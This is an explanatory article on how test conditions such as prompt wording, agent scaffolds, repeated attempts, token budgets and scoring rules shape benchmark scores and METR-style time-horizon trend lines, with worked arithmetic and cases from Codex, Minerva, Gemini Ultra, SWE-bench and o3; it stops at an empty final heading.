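# How changing prompts, scaffolds and test-time compute affects measured trends in AI capability

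## What a benchmark score measures, and how testing has changed since 2019

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. Researchers run a model on the tasks and publish a score, usually the percentage of tasks it completes. Most recent benchmarks test large language models, which are programs that read text and continue it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies quote the scores when they release a model, and forecasters plot the scores of successive models to judge how fast the technology is improving.

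A model's benchmark score also depends on the test conditions, meaning everything about the test apart from the model and the tasks. Whoever runs the test chooses how to word the question, whether the model can run code, how many tries it gets and when to cut it off. Even multiple-choice exams are run under different conditions. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 hard science questions with four options each, and the research group Epoch AI compared four widely used programs for running it. Each program words the prompt differently, and only two tell the model to think step by step. Their default temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, ranges from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried several settings on one open model, the exam was too short to distinguish their effects from noise. Test conditions matter far more when the model works through a long task with tools.

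### One task, step by step

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models (the most capable of their time), uses many tasks of this longer kind. In one of these tasks, the agent gets data files in one format and examples of the same kind of data in another. It has to work out the conversion rules and write a Python script that applies them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists this task at 56 minutes of skilled human work.

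The scaffold, the software around the model, starts by assembling a prompt containing the instructions, a description of the tools (here, running Python code and command-line instructions) and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with text, which at first might be a short plan and a command that lists the files. The scaffold finds the command, runs it inside a virtual machine and adds the output to the record. The model reads the longer record and writes its next command, perhaps to open one of the examples. Some turns later it runs a draft script, gets an error message and edits the script. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or the run hits its usage limit. A scoring program then marks the result between 0 and 1, and METR turns the mark into a pass or a fail using a threshold set for that task.

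Throughout, the model only turned text into text. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe how the scaffold, which they call a harness, selects the text the model sees, reads commands out of its replies, handles errors, shortens the record as it grows and stops the run. Any of these can determine the outcome. In METR's tests, davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, kept writing commands without the brackets that the scaffold required, even after a reminder about the format. A scaffold with looser rules could have run at least some of those commands.

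At the other extreme, the scaffold does nearly everything. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a benchmark of data-fetching tasks whose scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicate rows, kept going to the last page and submitted the final result, so the model only filled in blanks. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, while a simple rule-based program with no language model scored 96.8. The scorer was also faulty because it checked the shape of the output but never compared the values with the right answers. This is an unusually bad case, but it shows why researchers reserve the word "agent" for the combination of model and scaffold. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent test records, defines an agent as one model paired with one scaffold.

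### The conditions that vary

Two conditions concern the wording of the prompt. In few-shot prompting, the prompt includes a few similar questions with their answers before the real question, so that the model can pick up the format. In chain-of-thought prompting, also called step-by-step reasoning, the model is instructed to write out its working before it answers.

Tools let a model do more than write a reply, such as run code, edit files or search the web. The scaffold supplies the tools, manages the model's memory and decides when to stop, and different scaffolds can use the same model very differently. METR's basic scaffold, Modular, takes a single command from the model and runs it. Its Triframe scaffold has the model write a plan, then three candidate commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. The model scores each of the six candidates twice, and the scaffold runs the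 one with the highest average. A locked scaffold stays the same for every model in a comparison. Every model then gets the same setup, but Zhang and colleagues point out that any fixed design will suit some models better than others.

The number of attempts matters because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass@1 is the single-attempt score. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Averaging over repeated runs gives a steadier estimate of pass@1 but does not raise it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, reports that Claude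 Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks at least some of the time but only four reliably. METR expected each of these tasks to take humans more than 8 hours. *AgencyBench* (2026) uses pass@2 differently, to mean reaching the pass mark within two rounds of feedback.

A token budget is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model may read and write on one task. In long runs, reading uses most of the budget because the model rereads the whole record at every turn. If each of 250 turns adds 500 tokens, the record ends up at 125,000 tokens, but the model has read about 15.7 million in total. This is close to the 16 million tokens that *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives as the equivalent of a 250-turn limit on a set of software-repair tasks. Newer models also have a reasoning effort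 setting, which controls how much working they write before each reply. Longer runs, higher effort and extra attempts all add to test-time compute, which is the computing used when a model answers, not when it is trained.

Finally, the scoring rule determines whether partial work earns credit, whether a program or a second language model grades the answers, and which answer counts if the model may submit several. McFadyen and colleagues allow up to 999 submissions in one run and give credit if any is correct. When they counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most of their benchmarks.

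Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, scaffolds or extra compute. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model gets in a given test and the best score anyone could get from it. Nobody can observe that best score, so testers can only push a score up and treat the result as a lower bound, as McFadyen and colleagues do with their own results.

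### How the usual conditions changed

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, completed text. Testers gave it a question or the beginning of a passage and checked what followed. After GPT-3 came out in 2020, testers normally put worked examples in the prompt. Through 2021, a typical test still consisted of one prompt and one short continuation. Kwa and colleagues kept this format when they later measured models from that period. They wrote 66 tiny tasks, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and ran them with a few-shot prompt and no tools.

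In 2022, researchers at Google showed that models did better on arithmetic and reasoning questions when the examples in the prompt included the intermediate steps. A second technique from the same year had the model answer the same question many times and took the most common final answer. Both techniques left the model unchanged but had it generate more text per question, dozens of times more for the second.

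Agents with tools spread in 2023 and 2024. Most followed the ReAct pattern, which alternates reasoning with an action and its result. METR built both its Modular and Triframe scaffolds on this pattern. AgentBench, an influential 2023 test, had models write a "Thought" and an "Action" in each turn across eight environments. The exact test conditions from that period are hard to reconstruct. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) ranks AgentBench's paper the most open of the agent benchmark papers it audited, but finds no evaluation date, token count or cost in it.

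Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview. Their developers trained them to write out long reasoning before answering, whereas testers had previously used prompts to get models to reason step by step. Epoch AI finds that prompt wording now makes little difference to such models on simple exams. But METR switched from the scaffold it had used for earlier models to others for o1-preview and o1, because the two seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback.

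Since then, token budgets have grown by orders of magnitude. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the original scaffold allowed 100,000 tokens per problem, and later practice allowed 1 million. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 10 million, and their caps across seven benchmarks range from 5 million to 100 million. No model they tested could hold that much text at once, so their scaffold uses compaction, which replaces the earlier turns with a summary written by the model when the record passes 130,000 tokens.

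### From scores to a trend line

To forecast AI capability, people plot each model's score against its release date, fit a line and extend it. Percentage scores work badly for this because they stop at 100, and a benchmark that distinguished the models of 2021 can't distinguish those released a few years later. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* also points out that nobody has yet built the tests that will challenge the models of 2035. METR therefore replaced the percentage with a length of time.

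The method begins with people. Kwa and colleagues paid skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to attempt tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. (For 21 tasks they relied on estimates.) The 170 tasks ran from one second to 30 hours. They then ran each agent about eight times per task, recorded passes and failures, and fitted a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for probabilities:

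$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h_{\text{agent}} - \log t_{\text{task}})\cdot \beta_{\text{agent}}\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here t is the time the task takes skilled humans, and h and β are fitted for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half, so h, the agent's time horizon, is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The slope β determines how sharply success falls as tasks lengthen. For an agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.86, using natural logarithms, the formula predicts 77% success on 15-minute tasks and 23% on four-hour tasks. It also gives horizons for other success rates. This agent's 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

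A second fit relates the horizons to the models' release dates. It is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, log h = a + b·d, where h is the horizon and d is the release date, so the doubling time is log 2 divided by b. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for models from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, and extended the line to tasks that take a human a month.

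A two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI works for two hours, or that it has a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found difficulty nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Uncertainty in the human times affects the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026),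 a reanalysis, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR has changed the tasks too. Time Horizon 1.1, from early 2026, added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons measured with this version have recently grown about tenfold a year, or doubled every 110 days, against roughly threefold a year before 2024. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable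 Tasks* (2026), from Newsroom America.

Forecasters rely heavily on this trend line. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." Critics mostly question how well it reflects ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that time horizons on real research tasks are far shorter, and growing more slowly, than forecasts built on the chart assume.

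METR's formula assigns a time horizon to an agent, meaning a model in a particular scaffold with a particular budget, but its plot dates each point by the model alone. Any effect of a change in scaffold or budget between two points therefore counts as progress from one model to the next. METR ran most of its early models in Modular. By 2026 it was choosing for each new model among ReAct, Triframe and commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex, then checking whether the token budget had been large enough. GPT-2 could not hold enough text to run in METR's scaffolds, so METR entered a zero for it on every task longer than the tiny ones. Each decision is reasonable for a tester who wants to see a model at its best, and some would be hard to avoid, because a budget of millions of tokens would have been no use to a model from 2019. But they leave open how much of the rise in the line comes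 from the models and how much from the testing.

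## How changing test conditions bends a trend line

How much of a trend comes from the models and how much from the testing is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take the leading model released at time t. Write h_best for the longest time horizon that anyone could get from it and h_measured for the horizon that a tester reports. On a logarithmic scale, the elicitation gap g is the difference between the two:

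$$\log_2 h_{\text{measured}}(t) = \log_2 h_{\text{best}}(t) - g(t)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the gap counts doublings. A gap of 1 means that the tester found half of the best reachable horizon, and a gap of 2 means a quarter. The slope b of a trend line is the rate at which the logarithm of the horizon rises, so taking rates of change on both sides gives

$$b_{\text{measured}} = b_{\text{best}} - \frac{dg}{dt}$$

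The doubling time is 1/b. The second equation includes the rate at which the gap changes but not its size.

Suppose the best reachable horizon doubles every 200 days for 2,000 days, or ten times. If testers always measure half of it, their trend line is one doubling too low, but the measured horizon still doubles every 200 days. If they measure half of the first model's horizon and all of the last model's, the measured horizon doubles eleven times, or once every 182 days, so the shrinking gap exaggerates growth. If they measure all of the first model's horizon and half of the last model's, it doubles nine times, or once every 222 days, so the growing gap understates growth.

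A one-time change of method closes part of the gap at once. Suppose testers adopt a better scaffold halfway through the 2,000 days, and it doubles every later measurement. The trend line doubles every 200 days both before and after the change. But over the 500 days centered on the change, the measurements double 3.5 times, 2.5 from real progress and one from the scaffold, which gives a doubling time of 143 days. Anyone looking only at that window would conclude that progress had sped up.

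Real test series contain both kinds of change. Kwa and colleagues at METR spent two to three engineer-weeks each on improving the performance of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, and ran the others in the same scaffolds with minor changes at most. If the extra work paid off, it narrowed the gap for those two models by an unknown amount. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a plan for a controlled comparison on a benchmark of general assistant tasks, notes that METR acknowledged the gap but did not measure it with a controlled comparison. Token budgets can push in the other direction. McFadyen and colleagues find that tests with a fixed budget can increasingly understate the capabilities of newer models.

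Tasks that take humans equally long vary widely in difficulty for models, so an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's measured time horizon. This error cancels in the slope of the trend, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon. Uneven elicitation doesn't cancel in the same way, because it affects only some models.

### A factor of two over six years and over two

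If testers found only half of the best reachable horizon for the oldest models on the chart and all of it for the newest, one doubling of the measured growth came from better testing. The corrected doubling time is the length of the period divided by the number of doublings left after subtracting that one.

At Kwa and colleagues' doubling time of 207 days, six years contain 10.6 doublings. Removing one leaves 9.6, which raises the doubling time to about 229 days. For models since 2023, METR (2026) reported a doubling time of 131 days with its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Two years at that rate contain 5.6 doublings, and removing one raises the doubling time to about 160 days. The same correction lengthens the doubling time by 11% over six years and by 22% over two.

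If testers instead measured only half of the newest models' true horizons, the corrected doubling times would be 189 and 111 days. For the true doubling time to be twice the measured one, testers would have had to underestimate horizons at the old end of the six-year line by a factor of about 39, but at the old end of the two-year line by a factor of only about 7.

These figures use only the two ends of the line. METR fits its line by least squares, which uses every point, so the result depends slightly on which models the error affects. Suppose twelve models are spaced evenly over the six years. If testers missed a factor of two on the oldest model alone, the corrected doubling time is 216 days. If they missed it on the six oldest, it is 238 days. If the gap closed steadily from the first model to the last, it is again 229 days. In practice, seven of the twelve frontier models that Kwa and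 colleagues plotted date from 2024 and 2025, so the few early ones affect the slope more than in this example.

In a post on the limits of the method, METR (2026) argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, because the slope comes out much the same. This sixfold difference is 2.6 doublings, but with twelve evenly spaced models it would change the fitted slope by about a tenth, well within the uncertainty METR gives for its doubling time. The argument holds for a six-year line but would not carry over to a two-year line, where the same error at the first point would change the slope by about a fifth.

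The same contrast appeared when METR changed its task set for Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, while the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. An early GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, which widened the gap between them by about 0.8 doublings. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new tasks and to noise, and a relatively small share to new testing software, so this is not a clean example of a change in test conditions. METR also kept its old estimates for models from before 2023, which limited the change in the trend since 2019. But the equation applies to any error that differs between old and new models, whatever its cause.

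### Errors of level and errors of slope

An error in the slope shifts a long forecast far more than an error in the level. Kwa and colleagues calculate this from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A task that takes a human a month is 167 working hours, about eight doublings above 39 minutes, so the trend reaches it 4.8 years after o1's release. If the true doubling time were twice as long, that date would move back by another 4.8 years, but if o1's true horizon were half the measured one, it would move back by only one doubling, or 0.6 years.

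A constant elicitation gap puts the trend line at the wrong level, which makes forecast dates too late. If testers had measured only half the longest time horizon each model could reach, month-long tasks would come within reach 0.6 years sooner than forecast. A changing gap gives the trend line the wrong slope, and the resulting error grows with the distance of the forecast. Correcting a doubling time of 207 days to 229 delays a point eight doublings away by about half a year, and a point sixteen doublings away by a full year. Correcting 131 days to 160 delays them by about 0.6 and 1.3 years.

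This is why a tester who consistently under-elicits every model can still forecast well, while one who improves over time may not. Better elicitation of the latest model makes its measured horizon more accurate, but it makes the slope less accurate unless the tester also retests the older models the same way.

### What repeated attempts add

If a model gets k independent attempts at a task and succeeds on each with probability p, its chance of solving the task at least once is pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. Using a benchmark's average score as p overestimates pass@k for the whole benchmark, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and solves each of the rest half the time. Its pass@1 is 50%, but its pass@8 is only about 67%, because extra attempts don't help on the tasks it never solves. The formula with p = 0.5 gives 99.6%.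 METR found roughly this three-way split for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon.

The right method applies the formula to each task and then averages the results. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on how to spend a fixed budget of attempts, defines pass@k for a benchmark in this way. The average can never exceed what the formula gives for the mean success rate, and the two agree (beyond one attempt) only if every task has the same success rate. Three benchmarks with identical pass@1 can therefore look very different after more attempts:

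| How success rates are spread across tasks | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task at 50% | 50% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| Evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 89% | 99% |
| A third at 100%, a third at 50%, a third at 0% | 50% | 67% | 67% |

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced the Codex programming model, warns against putting the average success rate into the formula. It gives the example of three problems that Codex solves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average is 0.36, from which the formula predicts a pass@10 of 99%. Calculating pass@10 for each problem and then averaging gives 63%. The paper's own method generates 200 attempts per problem and calculates the chance that k attempts drawn at random from those 200 include a correct one.

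Getting this wrong can distort a trend in either direction. A forecaster who has a pass@8 of 67% for a new model, and wants a single-attempt score to compare with an older one, might run the formula for independent attempts backwards and get 13%. In the three-way example, the true score is 50%. The error is just as large for time horizons. Take an agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope β of 0.86 in METR's logistic curve. If attempts were independent and all tasks of the same length were equally hard, eight attempts would reach 50% on tasks where a single attempt succeeds 8.3% of the time. On that curve, those tasks take humans about 16 hours, so the horizon would seem to have doubled four times with no change in the model. If the agent fails many of the longer tasks on every attempt, most of that gain is not real.

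How quickly a score improves with more attempts depends on the hardest tasks. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied language models that attempted each of 128 mathematics problems many times. On each problem, the chance of failing every attempt fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the problems, that chance fell much more slowly, along a power law, in which each doubling of the number of attempts cuts it by a fixed proportion. They prove that a power law appears when enough problems have success rates close to zero, because more attempts eventually solve each hard problem but still leave harder ones unsolved.

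A tester can't see those problems without making many attempts. If a model attempts each of a thousand tasks once and succeeds on 500, it might solve every task half the time, which would make pass@2 75%, or it might always solve half the tasks and never solve the others, which would make pass@2 50%. Adding more tasks would not distinguish these two cases, but a second attempt at each task would. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that counts of successes in n attempts per task determine pass@k for k up to n, but in general do not determine it for any larger k, however many tasks there are.

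Singh and Singh then measured how much uncertainty remains, using a public set of 10,000 attempts per problem. They calculated the range of failure rates after 1,000 attempts that was consistent with the counts that 16 attempts per problem would give. The highest rate was 1.5 times the lowest in the best of their four cases and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. With 64 attempts, the range in one case narrowed almost to a single value. METR makes six to eight attempts per task, which is enough to estimate pass@6 or pass@8 directly, but any figure for 100 attempts would depend on an assumption about how hard the hardest tasks are.

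### Who picks the answer

Pass@k assumes that a person or program can always recognise the right answer among the k attempts. Automated tests often do this for software tasks. Most users have no such checker, and neither does a model that must submit a single answer.

Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex with extra training on HumanEval, their set of 164 programming problems. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when a perfect checker chose among them, but 44.5% when the checker chose the attempt whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average. A trend line that mixed the last two scores would show a rise of 33 points that came entirely from the choice of checker.

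Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, can lower a score as well as raise it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time. Five attempts include at least one right answer 83% of the time, but the right answer wins the vote only 16% of the time. If the model is right 60% of the time, the vote is right 68% of the time. Voting helps when the model is right more than half the time, or when its mistakes are scattered enough that the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. In the three-way example, voting leaves the score at 50%, provided each uncertain task has only one tempting wrong answer and the number of votes is odd.

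McFadyen and colleagues built this distinction into two test conditions. In one, the scaffold showed the model whether each submission was correct and ended the run at the first success. In the other, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved, so the model had to judge whether to continue. The pass@k formula doesn't fit either condition, because it assumes independent attempts and later submissions in a run build on earlier ones.

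The best settings also depend on the number of attempts. For one smaller Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the highest pass@1 and a temperature of 0.8 the highest pass@100, since more randomness produces more varied attempts and only one has to succeed. A tester who allows more attempts without adjusting the temperature gets a higher score but still leaves an elicitation gap, because a different temperature would raise the score further.

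### When one change helps some models more than others

Testing every model the same way solves the problem only if the conditions leave the same proportional gap between measured and achievable performance for every model. If a new scaffold multiplies the oldest model's time horizon by 1.5 and the newest model's by 3, the measured growth gains one doubling. Over six years, that shortens a doubling time of 207 days to 189, even with identical testing. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the change depends on the model.

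Interactions between prompt and model can also flatten a trend. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared prompts on 100 problems across three OpenAI models. With a bare question, GPT-4o solved 88% and GPT-5 solved 97%. Sculpting, the paper's name for an elaborate prompt full of constraints, added nine points for GPT-4o and none for GPT-5. So when both models get the same prompt, GPT-5 leads by nine points with the bare question and ties GPT-4o with Sculpting. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the sample is small and the scores are close to the maximum, which leaves GPT-5 little room to gain.

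Even a change in statistical method can affect some models more than others. Until March 2026, METR's curve fitting included a term that penalised steep curves, which METR later called a mistake. METR (2026) found that removing it cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. If the newest model's horizon fell by the full 20% and the oldest model's didn't change, the doubling time calculated from those two models would rise from 131 to 139 days over a two-year span, and from 207 to 213 days over a six-year span.

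Whether a change helps all models equally also depends on the scale used to measure it. In METR's formula, an agent with time horizon h has odds of (h/t)^β of succeeding at a task of length t. A scaffold that doubled these odds on every task, for every model, would multiply each horizon by 2^(1/β), which is 2.2 for an agent with β = 0.86 but only 1.6 for one with β = 1.5. A uniform improvement in the odds of success can therefore change the slope of a horizon trend if β differs between agents. METR's tests suggest that this effect may be small, because a statistical model with one β for all agents predicted held-out results better than one that fitted β separately for each.

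Whether a test condition helps older or newer models more has to be measured. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* tests the hypothesis that the choice of scaffold matters less for more capable models. If that is right, using a poor scaffold for every model would hold the older ones back most and exaggerate growth. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models make better use of large token budgets, so giving every model a small budget would hide growth. A test with a locked scaffold and a fixed budget may contain both errors, and the net effect on the slope depends on which is larger.

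## Published scores and the conditions behind them

Papers and posts announcing well-known scores often list the prompt, the number of attempts or the scaffold, so readers can check whether the conditions changed along with the model. Seven results from 2021 to 2026 were reported in enough detail for a comparison under matched or nearly matched conditions. The cases from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest because HumanEval, MATH and MMLU became too easy for leading models some time ago, but scores on these benchmarks still form the early part of long trend lines.

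### One answer or many, 2021 to 2023

OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts each and a perfect checker. The same paper also reports 72.3% for 100 attempts at the best temperature. These scores are for the main model, which did not have the extra training that the version discussed earlier had received.

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-J, an open model from the same year. It solved 11.6% of the problems with one attempt and 27.7% with 100, at the better of two temperature settings. Codex solved about two and a half times as many problems as GPT-J with either number of attempts. Comparing GPT-J's single-attempt score with Codex's 100-attempt score would give a ratio of six.

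Model size also gives a steady comparison. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), scores between the 85-million-parameter and 300-million-parameter versions of Codex with either one attempt or 100. The claim that training on code was worth at least a twentyfold increase in size therefore doesn't depend on the number of attempts. The gap in percentage points, however, grows from 17 with one attempt to 45 with 100.

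On APPS, a harder benchmark of contest-style problems, only Codex was tested under the better conditions. With a single attempt, it solved 4.1% of the introductory problems, and GPT-Neo, a smaller open model that had trained on APPS itself, solved 3.9%. Chen and colleagues then had Codex write 1,000 solutions per problem, discarded those that failed the three examples in the problem statement, and submitted one of the rest, which raised its score to 22.8%. This is a fair measure of what Codex could do, because the examples come with the problem and any user could filter the same way. But the GPT-Neo figures came from the paper that introduced APPS, which reported no filtered score.

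Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) introduced Google's Minerva in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They trained Google's general model PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages with mathematical notation, then tested it on MATH, a set of 12,000 school mathematics problems, with the same four worked examples in every prompt. The largest version solved 33.6% of the problems with one answer per problem and 50.3% with a majority vote over 64 answers.

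The best published score before that was 6.9%, from GPT-2, so the headline gain was 43 points. PaLM scored 8.8% with one answer, so the further training accounts for about 25 points and the voting for about 17 more. The paper doesn't report a voting score for PaLM on MATH or for OpenAI's davinci-002, which scored 19.1% with one answer.

GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, has a score for every combination of model and condition, and voting matters far more there than the new model does:

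- With one answer, PaLM solved 56.5% and Minerva 58.8%.
- With a vote over 40 answers, PaLM solved 74.4%, according to an earlier paper on voting, and Minerva 78.5%.

Minerva's further training added two to four points, and voting added 18 to 20. A chart comparing PaLM with one answer to Minerva with a vote would show a rise of 22 points, most of it from voting.

Lewkowycz and colleagues were wary of pass@k because a model given enough attempts can get some answers right by luck. A mid-sized Minerva solved 27.6% of MATH with one answer, 43.4% with a vote over 256 answers, and 84.5% when a problem counted as solved if any of the 256 was correct. The researchers read problems that the model got wrong by vote but right in exactly one attempt, and estimated that in 30% of them the model had reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. With such cases removed, they estimated that the 84.5%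 score would be above 68%.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

In December 2023 Google announced that its new model, Gemini Ultra, was the first to beat human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) gives the model's score as 90.04%, against 89.8% for the experts and 86.4% for the best earlier model, OpenAI's GPT-4.

GPT-4 scored 86.4% with five example questions in the prompt and one direct answer to each question. For its score, Gemini Ultra wrote 32 chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them agreed, the majority answer was used. Otherwise, the model's single most likely answer without any reasoning was used. Google set the agreement threshold on a separate batch of questions.

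The team published both like-for-like comparisons in the same table. With five examples and no reasoning, GPT-4 led Gemini Ultra 86.4% to 83.7%. With 32 reasoned answers, Gemini Ultra led 90.04% to 87.29%. The order changed because the 32-answer procedure added more than six points to Gemini Ultra's score and less than one to GPT-4's. Neither model beat the human score without that procedure.

The announcement made a similar comparison on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. It put Gemini Ultra more than five points ahead of the previous best, GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. But Gemini Ultra scored 62.4% with a vote over 32 answers per question, while GPT-4V scored 56.8% with one. With one answer per question, Gemini Ultra scored 59.4%, a lead of 2.6 points. The team said that Gemini Ultra won in five of the six disciplines, but it won in four when both models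 gave one answer per question.

Every figure here comes from the Gemini Team's own tables. But a chart of MMLU records would show 90.04% as the next point after 86.4%.

### GPT-4 on SWE-bench

Changing the scaffold can affect scores more than changing the number of answers. *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced a benchmark of 2,294 real problems reported by users of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to fix each problem by editing the project's code.

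In the original test, a search program picked out files that seemed relevant to the report and pasted them into the prompt, and the model wrote its whole fix in one reply. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, and GPT-4 solved about 1% in this kind of setup. The abstract describes tasks that require work in "execution environments" and coordinated changes across several files, but a model that replies once can't run anything or look at a file the search missed.

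The following spring, *SWE-agent* (2024) presented a scaffold that lets the model search the code, edit files, run it and try again. GPT-4 solved about 12% of the same problems with this scaffold. Much of the research went into designing the commands the model uses to operate the computer, not into the model.

The best published score rose from 2% to 12% in seven months because of a change in scaffold, not a newer model. GPT-4, which got the higher score, came out before Claude 2 and did slightly worse than it with file retrieval. GPT-4's elicitation gap in the retrieval test was at least 11 points. Researchers have since compared scaffolds under controlled conditions on the later versions SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and Epoch AI has re-run older models on SWE-bench Verified.

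### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Both the model and its test conditions changed between those dates.

*OpenAI's o3*, an article published in the newsletter Interconnects the week the model was announced, reports that the best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to 25%. The released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. The gain over earlier models was therefore 23 points by OpenAI's figure and about 8 by Epoch AI's. Epoch AI tested a different version of the model and used a later version of the problem set, so even 8 points is only an approximate like-for-like gain.

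The record is fuller for ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the test, ran a preview of o3 on 100 private puzzles at two levels of compute, as OpenAI had asked. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results:

- With 6 samples per puzzle, the preview solved 75.7%, used 33.5 million tokens and cost about $26 a puzzle.
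- With 1,024 samples per puzzle, it solved 87.5%, used 5.7 billion tokens and cost about $4,560 a puzzle.

Using 170 times as many tokens raised the score by 12 points. The costs are estimates because the preview had no public price. ARC Prize has revised them as OpenAI published prices for related models, and the current estimates assume $80 per million tokens, the price of o3-pro. Paying a person to solve one of these puzzles costs about $5.

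The released o3 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. ARC Prize counted the seven puzzles without answers at medium effort as wrong, and leaving them out would raise the score to 57%. At high effort the model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because answers to the easiest puzzles tended to come back first. ARC Prize published the released model's cost per task only for the harder ARC-AGI-2, where it was $1.22 at low effort and $2.52 at medium.

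OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that customers could not get as much test-time compute as the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop from 87.5% to 53% came from the change in model and how much from the reduced compute.

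The choice between the two o3 scores changes the shape of the trend. The best earlier score from OpenAI's GPT series was 5%, for GPT-4o in 2024. A chart that includes the high-compute preview rises more than 80 points within the year, then falls 35 when o3 was released. A chart of only released models rises 48 points, a year later, and never falls. After the o3 test, ARC Prize began requiring every reported result to include its cost.

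### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

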